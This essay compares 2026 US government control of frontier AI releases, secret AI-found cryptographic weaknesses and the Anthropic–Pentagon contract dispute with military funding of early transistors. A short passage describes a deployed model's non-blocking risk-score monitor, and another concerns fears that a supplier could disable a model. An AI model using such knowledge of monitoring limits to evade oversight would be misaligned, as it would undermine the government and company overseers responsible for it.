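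The settlement also gave officials a continuing role. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists terms from a letter by Lutnick that Reuters had seen. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could restore the controls if the company failed to meet these commitments. Anthropic also promised government evaluators more early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security. It had already cooperated on such testing for almost two years, but the settlement gave it a strong reason to continue.

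Bell's notice worked because the military services let the date pass and could do little once the details were published. Anthropic involved the government before the launch, but officials still acted three days after it.

### A request to OpenAI

On June 26, with Fable still offline, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI had told officials about its plans and the model's capabilities, and said it was limiting the launch at their request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned to make the model available to everyone. These statements appear in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which also cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had approved a broad launch.

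It is less clear who chose the partners. PYMNTS reported that the administration approved them, while OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 resembles the transistor's more closely than any other release in 2026. In both cases, a company told officials what it was about to announce and they had a chance to object. Officials let the transistor announcement go ahead, but they objected to OpenAI's plans, and the company gave way. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, as far as its public statements show, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, regards the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. That seems reasonable, though OpenAI may also have thought that officials had a point about GPT-5.6, or wanted their goodwill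 for other reasons.

### The unpublished framework

The executive order had given officials until August 1 to finish the voluntary framework, and they met the deadline. On August 3, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day, officials discussed it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that those present agreed to it.

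The public knows the framework's contents only through press reports, mostly from unnamed sources. Nolan reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, but that a person familiar with the briefing said it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. The government then keeps it in a high-security environment and logs access in detail. Axios reported that employees would have limited access to models during this time, so a company apparently could not freely use its own model while officials examined it.

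The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. This could benefit some smaller companies, which would avoid a review that their larger competitors face. But smaller and open-source developers worry that customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval, and they object that the government settled the rules with a handful of dominant firms. Some companies do not know whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to. The omission is also odd for security reasons, since many of the Chinese models that worry U.S. officials are open-weight, and nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it.

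The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that were still unclear, including which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

In the autumn of 2026, a small AI company could read Executive Order 14409 but not the framework that put it into practice. Bell's lawyers had been better off in this respect in 1948, because they could read the executive order on classification that applied at the time.

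Critics from different political camps say the system is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary preapproval regime, and the Center for American Progress makes the same criticism in slightly different words. This description fits the cases of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 fairly well. It is less clear whether every developer needs approval in practice, because nobody outside the process knows how many companies have launched a model without approval. The White House has defended the order as a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security.

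Anthropic's complaint was narrower. In its statement on the directive, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process, set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill to put such oversight under civilian control, made a similar point about openness in Nolan's piece, saying that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

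### Secret findings in cryptography

The government has also become involved in what companies publish about their models' discoveries. Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems thought to be too hard for an attacker to solve. If an AI model finds an easier way to solve one, the company that runs it has to decide whom to tell and how much to disclose.

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses of this kind while testing unreleased models, and reported them to the government. The public first heard about this on December 2, in a joint statement by the NSA, the White House's cyber director and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The agencies said American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but did not name the companies or the encryption methods. They saw no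 "immediate and widespread threat" but wanted organisations to upgrade quickly.

The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators to find and remove several older methods, including some that websites widely use. The NSA did not say in the guidance that anyone had broken these methods. The government had never approved any of them for these networks, so an outsider could not safely infer from the list which ones had the new weaknesses.

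On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that gave a little more detail. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and do not affect the government's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They said they had reported the discoveries promptly and had since worked with the government in "close consultation on what to disclose and when".

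Bell Labs decided for itself what to say about the transistor and when to say it, but in this case the government helped make both decisions. It is unclear from the statement whose view would have prevailed in a disagreement, and the companies may well have wanted most of the secrecy themselves. They also reported the weaknesses while still deciding what to make public, whereas Bell told the military services only when its announcement was ready. Claude Shannon's secret wartime theory of ciphers became public within about four years, but Anthropic and OpenAI have given no date for releasing their methods.

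### The lattice papers

On November 30, two days before the agencies' warning, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Many readers connected the papers to the warning. Matishak and Martin wrote on December 2 that it was unclear whether the warning referred to the papers, though they noted that the warning mentioned several companies and that the NSA had not changed its lattice-based standards. Three days later, the companies confirmed in a joint statement that the secret weaknesses were unrelated to the papers.

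Anthropic followed Bell's practice more closely with the lattice results. It showed them to the government and a panel of outside cryptographers, then published them so that others could check the work. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for existing security systems, although they lowered its long-term confidence in one kind of lattice. Publication was probably easier because neither the company nor the government had much reason to fear that an attacker would use the results soon.

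### The reported pause

On December 6, a day after the joint statement, VandeHei (2026) reported in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the government had gone further and asked the companies to pause this research. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused.

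Axios named no source for the request. The companies' statement supports other parts of the story, such as the discoveries and the long private discussions, but does not mention a pause. VandeHei also reports that the agencies' warning came sooner than the companies had expected. This is consistent with the timing, since the government made the discoveries public three days before the companies commented.

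The NSA responded on December 8, but accounts of its response differ. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency disputed the claim that it had asked companies to pause. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency did not say whether it had asked them to pause or narrow their research. Both could be right if the NSA denied slowing AI in general but did not address the specific question, which would leave the Axios report neither confirmed nor clearly refuted.

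VandeHei also writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. The claim that models were pulled back is easier to believe, because the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the limited launch of GPT-5.6 are public. Neither officials nor any developer has publicly said that a model was rejected outright.

### Whether delay helps

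The case for holding back a dangerous model or finding is that defenders can use the time. Project Glasswing is good evidence for this in ordinary software, where a maintainer can often repair a flaw soon after hearing about it. Its first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, and later attackers could not use the ones they repaired.

Encryption takes much longer to replace. Matishak and Martin report that a presidential order in June gave government agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum methods, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems by mid-2027. If competitors are only 6 to 12 months behind, as Anthropic estimated for Mythos, secrecy alone would stop protecting most organisations long before they had finished. Secrecy could still give them a useful head start, but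 only if the government tells them to hurry, as it did in December.

Later upgrades also cannot protect messages that an adversary has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read once they can decrypt it. Any delay in the spread of a new attack has some value for that data, because many secrets matter less after a few years.

Fear of theft can justify a pause in research where it might not justify secrecy. A spy could still steal files and models from a company that keeps a method secret, but would find much less to steal if the company never developed it. But a foreign laboratory might develop the method anyway. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If that happens, a pause would leave American defenders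 unaware of a weakness that others could exploit.

The discoveries give Goldwasser's argument some support, because two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months and a third could probably do the same. However, the companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. Bell had similar reasons to worry about Purdue in 1948. But Goldwasser's argument is about research and does not imply that a company should publish a working attack. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently agree, since they cite the argument while keeping their own methods secret.

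Even a brief announcement can help competitors by telling them there is something to find. The joint statement reveals that existing AI models can find mathematical weaknesses in widely used encryption, which might lead a well-funded laboratory to search for such weaknesses itself. The government could hardly have avoided revealing this while urging thousands of organisations to replace their systems.

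Secrecy also encourages rumours. In June, *The Economist* quoted Senator Mark Warner's account of a briefing in which General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, said that an AI tool had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* describes how the remark spread on social media about a week later as a story that Anthropic's model had "hacked the NSA". The article explains that this was false and that the agency had authorised the test itself. Fable was offline at the time and the government had given no detailed public reason, so people had little else to explain the ban.

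## How military money steered transistor development

Officials can influence a company's research without reviewing or classifying it, by paying for the parts they want, as the Pentagon now does at some AI companies. AT&T had paid for the invention of the transistor, so the armed services had no say in what Bell Labs was looking for. In 1949 the Army, Navy and Air Force began funding transistor work there through joint contracts, which the Army Signal Corps ran. The Signal Corps, which handled the Army's communications, already knew the subject. According to Mowery, it had continued to fund germanium research at Purdue after the war.

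The contracts added to a large company programme. Mervin Kelly wrote in *The Transistor*, a June 1958 issue of Bell's magazine, that almost a third of the laboratory's work for the telephone system went into a new technology built around the transistor. Mowery reports that the federal government paid for nearly 25% of semiconductor research and development across the industry in the late 1950s, so companies paid for most of their research themselves. The armed services had more influence over which inventions engineers turned into products and how soon factories could make them.

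### Paying for factories

In the early 1950s companies could make transistors only in small numbers and with inconsistent results. J. E. Genther, a manufacturing engineer at Western Electric, recalled in *The Transistor* that no two point-contact transistors seemed to behave alike. Engineers left some in the factory's gatehouse, which had no air conditioning, and found that heat and humidity changed them. Radio-Electronics' *Transistor Production at All-Time High Level* (1952) put total American output that spring at nearly 8,500 a month. Western Electric made 6,000 of these, Raytheon 1,000, General Electric 800 and RCA 400.

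By 1953 the Department of Defense was paying for pilot production lines at these four companies and at Sylvania. A pilot line is a small one on which engineers work out how to manufacture something in quantity. Ward (2013), in *Western Electric GA-53233 and GF-45011 1950s Vanguard Satellite Transistors*, says that the Signal Corps also paid for an entire Western Electric plant, set up in Laureldale, Pennsylvania, in 1952 solely to make semiconductors.

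At least four of the five companies were already producing transistors, so the services were mainly buying extra capacity and better methods. Civilian customers were too few at the time to justify so much capacity. Mowery suggests the spending also convinced companies that military demand would last, which encouraged them to invest their own money.

Civilian buyers benefited later, because costs fell as companies gained experience. Mowery cites an estimate that each doubling of cumulative output cut the production cost of early semiconductor devices by 20 to 30%. If a transistor costs *c* to make and each doubling saves a fraction *r*, then after *n* doublings it costs

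c × (1 − r)ⁿ.

Invention & Technology's *The Revolution In Your Pocket* says that the industry had made only about a million germanium transistors by 1954. Bell's magazine reports that 29 million transistors were sold in 1957 alone, so cumulative output had doubled almost five times. If each doubling cut costs by 20 to 30 percent, five doublings would reduce a cost of $10 to between $1.70 and $3.30. The services bought much of the early output, but manufacturers of portable radios used millions of the later transistors, so civilian orders were also responsible for a good part of the fall in cost.

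### How much the services bought

According to History of Computer Communications' *The Transistor*, Western Electric and a few other companies had made about 90,000 point-contact transistors by 1952, and sold them mainly to the military. Its yearly figures for all semiconductor devices, including diodes, divide between the federal government and other buyers as follows:

| Year | Government share | Bought by the government ($ million) | Bought by others ($ million) |
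|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 38% | 15 | 25 |
| 1956 | 36% | 32 | 58 |
| 1957 | 36% | 54 | 97 |
| 1958 | 39% | 81 | 129 |
| 1959 | 45% | 180 | 216 |
| 1960 | 48% | 258 | 284 |

The government's share of transistors alone was much higher, according to the same history. The increase in 1959 and 1960 came after the Air Force decided in 1958 to use semiconductors in its Minuteman missile.

Military purchases probably mattered more to new companies than research contracts did. Mowery reports that new firms, including Texas Instruments and Fairchild, received only 22% of federal research contracts in 1959 but made 63% of semiconductor sales. The military services gave most of their research money to established electronics companies but often bought from the new ones.

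### What the services wanted

Military equipment had to be small because soldiers, aircraft and missiles carried it. J. A. Baird of Bell Labs wrote in *The Transistor* that a single type of Army communications unit had used more than ten tons of batteries in one month of the Second World War. Western Electric's first military products with large numbers of transistors were two sets that sent radar data about aircraft over telephone lines. The smaller one used 40 vacuum tubes and 200 transistors, and was a fifth of the size and weight of the 370-tube set it replaced.

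In 1949 two Signal Corps scientists, Moe Abramson and Stanislaus Danko, found a way to push component wires through holes in a printed circuit and solder all the connections in a single dip. Manufacturers later adopted this as the standard way to make circuit boards, according to the U.S. Army's *Historical Innovations pave the way for current microelectronic mission at CECOM*.

But AT&T wanted small components too. Bell Laboratories Record (1955) mentioned aircraft and guided missiles as reasons for miniaturisation, along with the space that smaller parts would save in a telephone system with billions of components. D. F. Hoth, who wrote about systems planning in Bell's 1958 review, seems to have been right in saying that engineers were already shrinking equipment before the transistor, and that military needs and money sped this up.

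Resistance to heat is better evidence of military influence. An aircraft could go from a desert runway to very cold air within minutes, and Baird wrote that germanium transistors had trouble with such conditions. Bell's two TRADIC machines, experimental bombing computers sponsored by the Air Force, needed cooling for their transistors. Silicon tolerates heat better than germanium but is harder to purify, because molten silicon reacts with almost any container. Hashimoto (1998), in *Science after 1940*, says that Bell Labs pursued silicon instead of germanium to meet a military order. The Japanese electronics industry concentrated on germanium, which was good enough for consumer products. Hashimoto points out that a television did not need transistors that could survive strong radiation or temperatures above 100°C.

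By 1958, however, Bell's engineers also had civilian reasons to like silicon. A silicon transistor leaks very little current when switched off, which is useful in a telephone exchange, where most of the equipment is switches. Genther expected that making everything from silicon with one common process would reduce costs. The military order may have started Bell's work on silicon earlier than the telephone business would have, without diverting Bell from the technology it eventually wanted.

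The services also wanted transistors that worked at high frequencies, for radio and radar. Around 1954 Bell learned to make much thinner layers by diffusing impurities into solid germanium or silicon in a furnace. Germanium transistors made this way could amplify signals above 500 million cycles per second, at least ten times the earlier limit, and some flew on the first American satellites. In 1958 military designers still had to choose between germanium's speed and silicon's tolerance of heat. Telephone engineers wanted speed too. An experimental repeater, a device that restores weakened signals along a line, could handle more than 150 conversations at once with the new transistors, compared with 12 for a vacuum-tube model that used 30 times as much power.

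Military and civilian buyers differed most over price. Both needed reliable transistors, since a failure could ruin a missile or cut off a telephone customer. The telephone company also needed them to be cheap, because tubes and relays already did most of the same jobs. Hoth admitted that after ten years transistors had had "only a minor impact on the telephone plant". Missile designers could pay more. In the Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missile, Bell used transistors to duplicate the circuits that kept the warhead from exploding near its launch crew, so that no single failed part could set it off. Genther wrote that manufacturing engineers had often given up low cost for better performance.

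The military did not always choose well by its own standards. Electronic Industries (1959) described a paper on the misuse of transistors, which complained of constant military pressure to replace every tube. The paper argued that in many cases tubes, or a mix of tubes and transistors, could have been cheaper, safer and more reliable. It also accused civilian buyers of being preoccupied with the "glamour" of semiconductors.

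Military orders also helped keep the point-contact transistor in use, because its strength as a switch suited military computers. Bell built the Navy a machine that could track up to 50 aircraft, using point-contact transistors running at three million pulses a second. Riordan and Hoddeson say that the point-contact transistor had almost no commercial impact in its first decade, and that only Western Electric seriously tried to make it in quantity. Bell used some in its telephone network, but there would have been much less reason to manufacture them without the military.

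### The 2N560 and the Nike Zeus missile

A military requirement could change how a factory worked. One example is the 2N560, a fast silicon switching transistor that Western Electric announced in August 1958. The Army was then developing Nike Zeus, missiles meant to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads, and expected to need so many transistors that hand assembly would be too slow.

On June 26, 1959, Western Electric began work under an Army contract to mechanise production of the 2N560, three other transistors and a family of diodes. Reppert's *Production Engineering Measure*, the company's report on the first phase, describes the machines. Some scored slices of silicon and split them into tiny wafers, and others inspected the wafers. More machines bonded each good wafer to a metal base and attached fine wires to it. Another welded a metal can over the top in a controlled atmosphere to protect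 the silicon from contamination. The last few painted, labelled and packed the finished transistors.

The contract called for a line that could make 8,500 transistors a week in two daily shifts, all to the required specifications. That would be about 440,000 a year, less than 2% of what American companies had sold in 1957. The Army was paying for a dependable supply of particular transistors, though it could have bought far more ordinary ones on the open market.

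By the end of 1962 Western Electric had mechanised 28 production steps for the transistors and diodes, and test runs indicated that it had met its goals without loss of quality. But the expected requirements for Nike Zeus had been falling since 1961, and the Army never deployed the system. The company kept the machines in use by modifying some of them for two other transistors and assigning nine machines to making these.

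Under this contract, the Army paid for equipment to make the 2N560 in quantity, not for its invention, since the transistor was already on sale or close to it. Genther had written in 1958 that Western Electric wanted to mechanise production anyway, but that this made sense only once designs had stopped changing. The contract let the company mechanise without waiting for civilian demand to justify the expense.

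### Misa's argument and the replies

In "Military Needs, Commercial Realities, and the Development of the Transistor, 1948–1958", a 1985 chapter, the historian Thomas Misa argues that the Signal Corps did much more than buy what companies offered. The volume containing the chapter, by Allison, Buck and colleagues, calls the Signal Corps's role "entrepreneurial". The Corps saw uses for an unproven device, paid to develop it, found manufacturers and supplied the first customers. It also helped with publicity; Mowery, citing Misa, reports that the military distributed 3,000 copies of the 1951 symposium's proceedings at public expense.

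Brock's *An Existential Entrepreneur* extends the idea to the miniature circuits that followed. Military planners identified what was holding electronics back, including unreliable parts, size, weight, manufacturing cost and the difficulty of assembling complex circuits, and started programmes to deal with each problem. The services cared about price, but they were willing to pay a high one until it came down.

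The opposing view is that companies were already heading in this direction for their own reasons. After the war RCA chose to turn from military contract research towards its own needs, according to *RCA History*, and in 1948 three of its eight new applied projects were on "crystal amplifiers". AT&T spent heavily for years on transistors for its network before it could use many of them. Transistors also had a civilian market that owed little to military specifications. Hearing aids could use expensive transistors because the transistors saved on batteries, and the first all-transistor radio went on sale in 1954, when companies sold 1.3 million transistors, according to *Invention & Technology*.

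Texas Instruments offers evidence for both sides, because it pursued a military market with silicon and a civilian market with germanium. In May 1954 it surprised the industry by announcing working silicon transistors, which the armed services soon used in radar and missiles. IEEE Spectrum's *The Lost History of the Transistor* describes how Bell Labs had made a silicon transistor a few months earlier. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments did not want to wait until silicon was ready for mass production, so he looked for a consumer product that could use germanium.

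A company's motives are also hard to infer from whose money it spent. The military paid for little of Jack Kilby's work developing the integrated circuit at Texas Instruments in 1958. But Mowery argues that the prospect of large military orders worked like a prize, because the company invested its own funds in something that would meet military requirements. On this view, a privately funded budget could still reflect military priorities. A company could also use a military contract to pay for work it already wanted to do.

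Historians have had a similar debate about university physics. Hashimoto describes how Paul Forman and Stuart Leslie argued that military money had diverted research from the course it would otherwise have taken. Daniel Kevles doubted that there was any "true" physics for it to depart from. Roger Geiger argued that without military support there would have been much less university research. Geiger's point applies even better to transistor factories, where military money bought capacity that companies would have been slow to build themselves.

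### What evidence would settle it

Even yearly figures for the military's share of Bell's spending cannot settle whether military money steered transistor development. It would be more useful to know when Bell started each project and who asked for it. Misa's best example would be strong if managers opened a silicon project only after receiving a military order, having previously turned it down as too expensive, but much weaker if they opened one with company money before any officer requested it.

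Early specifications and sales records would also help. If a heat limit appeared in an Army requirement before it appeared in a company's catalogue, that would suggest military influence. But if telephone or computer companies were paying extra for silicon before military orders lowered its price, silicon probably would have succeeded without the military.

Japanese companies built a large industry on germanium, which suggests that consumer demand alone did not make silicon urgent. The comparison with the United States is rough, because Japan also differed in other ways. Its Ministry of International Trade and Industry encouraged work on germanium, although Hashimoto warns against giving the ministry too much credit, and Japanese companies had no telephone monopoly like AT&T among their customers.

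Misa is probably right that military money influenced the pace and scale of early production and the early attention to silicon. The case is weaker for small size and high frequency, because Bell wanted both for its telephone network. Nobody has shown that military money made Bell abandon a promising civilian line of research, which would be the clearest sign of steering.

### The conditions attached to the money

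Military contracts also brought secrecy. According to Mowery, Bell's managers feared in 1948 that the services might classify the transistor even though they had not funded it, but the services did not demand this. Once the services paid for some of the work, they could restrict it through the contract.

In practice, secrecy covered the transistor's uses more often than the transistor itself. Baird wrote in *The Transistor* that security regulations prevented him from describing many military applications, especially the newest. Yet the same issue explained how Bell made its latest transistors and how fast they were. Even military computers could become public fairly quickly. Bell finished the first TRADIC machine for the Air Force in January 1954 and presented it at a conference that December, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Transistor*. Reppert's roughly 600-page report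 on the Nike Zeus production machines was unclassified, although a competitor could have learned a lot from it.

Other papers came with much stricter terms. *Summary of Microminiaturization Program* (Rutkin, 1959) described an Army laboratory's work on shrinking electronic circuits. The report was Confidential and carried a warning about the espionage laws. Recipients could use it only for military purposes, got no licence to its inventions and had to return it when they no longer needed it. A company engineer who read such a report and later had a similar idea for a commercial product might have had trouble proving where the idea came from.

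Secrecy could also make military experience less useful to industry. According to Hashimoto, the 1984 book *The Militarization of High Technology* argued that researchers on classified projects did not know what other groups were doing and became too specialised for civilian work. That may have been true of some weapons projects, but Bell's transistor engineers moved between military and telephone work and published a great deal. The more immediate burden on them was personal, because anyone who worked on a classified contract needed a security clearance. In 1953 the Senate investigated alleged spies at the Signal Corps' own laboratories at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey.

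## Defence contracts and classified work at AI companies

Bell Labs had built military equipment throughout the Second World War, so its transistor contracts with the armed services in 1949 continued an existing relationship. Several leading AI companies, by contrast, had rules against military work and dropped them only recently. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models. The company then deleted that phrase but still told customers not to use its models to develop weapons or hurt people.

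Other AI companies followed within about a year. In November 2024 Meta, whose terms for its Llama models ruled out military use, made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. The same week, Anthropic announced that it would offer its Claude models to defence and intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers. In December OpenAI partnered with the weapons maker Anduril to work on defences against drones. Google had promised in 2018 not to design AI for weapons, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. It removed the promise from its published principles in February 2025.

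That summer the Department of Defense awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. (The Trump administration calls it the Department of War.) Anthropic's agreement later broke down in a public dispute, and the lawsuits that followed produced an unusually detailed account of how a company's model reaches the military. Much of that account is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

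### Putting a model on a classified network

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's role was limited to delivering the model to the department or one of its main contractors. Before anyone could use a new model for real work, cloud companies and the department tested its security and behaviour. Evaluators gave it prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with earlier results and human responses. Anthropic answered questions and dealt with feedback, but did not run or supervise the tests.

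Once a model was in use, Anthropic could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The model did not learn from its users, and to update it Anthropic had to train a complete replacement, which went through testing again. Anthropic therefore could not have withdrawn Claude Gov overnight, the way it withdrew the public version of Fable 5 in June 2026.

Commercial versions of Claude have safeguards that scan for harmful activity and sometimes block it. Claude Gov had only a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score. The monitor could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. These details come mainly from Anthropic's declarations, but Judge Lin notes that the government offered no evidence against them.

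Anthropic's contract prohibited mass surveillance of Americans. Suppose an analyst on a classified network had asked Claude to combine the phone locations, purchases and social media posts of a million Americans. Claude might have refused because of its training. If it had complied, the monitor might have recorded a high score, but Anthropic would not have learned of the breach unless somebody told the company. In practice, Anthropic relied on the department to obey the contract.

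The Pentagon also offers commercial models on an unclassified platform called GenAI.mil. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports mixed reviews from officials who use it. One official paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil was not connected to the official's email. The armed services often used transistors before civilians did, but officials may now have better AI tools at home than at work.

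### Two prohibited uses

By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon can select and attack people without a human decision.

For about two years, these limits caused little trouble. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

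Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for them and that a mistake could kill people. The company defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that the law had not kept up with the technology. An agency may lawfully hold many separate facts about people, but until recently it would have needed an enormous staff to combine them. An AI model could let it do so with far fewer people and no change in the law, so a promise to obey the law would not have addressed Anthropic's concern.

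The department mainly argued that elected and appointed officials, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later made the same argument in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, put it more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but objected to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over its lawful uses.

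Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, also had practical worries. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either prohibition. No commander would want to depend on such a call during an attack. Judge Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in approving operations, and Amodei publicly denied that the company had ever tried to limit the use of its technology case by case.

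The suspicion grew after the American operation of January 3, 2026, to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in which Claude had apparently played some part. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's use in the operation. Michael wrote that the episode made officials doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic had no objection to this use. An executive's question to a contractor is weak evidence that a company would sabotage an operation, but officers would understandably dislike hearing about it during a dispute over the company's terms.

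### The ultimatum

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. It is hard to reconcile treating Claude as too dangerous to use with treating it as essential.

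Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for unrelated work, such as answering customers' emails.

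Hegseth signed the formal designation later, on March 3, relying on a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before. Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft of a contract.

The department then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and several civilian agencies cut off access within days. By September 10, Michael had told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said that soldiers who used Palantir's Maven system, which grew out of the project Google's employees had protested against, preferred ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. Michael had an obvious interest in calling the change a success. He also said that the Pentagon had made a mistake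 by relying on a single model, whoever made it, but that supports using several suppliers more than it supports excluding one.

In the 1950s, the Defense Department helped save AT&T from being broken up because it needed the company's work. Anthropic's usefulness gave it much less protection, probably because the Pentagon had other suppliers ready. But by April, a few weeks after agencies had removed Claude, government officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

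### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's statement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. These terms sound close to what Anthropic had wanted, which raises the question of why the department accepted them from OpenAI after punishing Anthropic.

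Differences in wording may explain why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms but not Anthropic's. A ban on surveillance that is already illegal would not restrict the Pentagon any further, while Anthropic wanted to rule out some surveillance that might be legal. "Human responsibility" is also weaker than a ban on autonomous weapons, since an officer can be responsible for a weapon that chooses its own targets. In a memorandum to his staff, Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" the "safety layer" that OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon, though he was writing about a rival that had just taken his company's place.

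MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review* reports that the full text of OpenAI's and Google's classified agreements is not public. Google presumably accepted "any lawful use" in some form, because Hegseth had told the Pentagon to include it in every AI contract. It is unclear whether Google got any limits or technical safeguards in return. By early May the Pentagon had also reached agreements with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and SpaceX, according to MediaPost.

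### Memorandum 11

On June 5, the president made part of the Pentagon's position general policy in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires the military and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system they depend on. A company also may not materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can achieve this "through contractual clauses or other means".

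The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with this policy. This covers subcontractors too. An agency can make exceptions for up to a year at a time but must report them to the White House within 30 days. Refusing one contract term might not count as a repeated pattern, but a cautious company might accept the term to avoid the risk. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects officials to turn the policy into contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

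Anthropic could have accepted some of the memorandum. The company already could not switch off or alter Claude on the Pentagon's networks, and its employees did not need to approve individual operations. The memorandum also prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but the main disagreement was about surveillance that the law might allow, on which it adds no firm limit. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the memorandum pays only lip service to constitutional rights and privacy law (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026).

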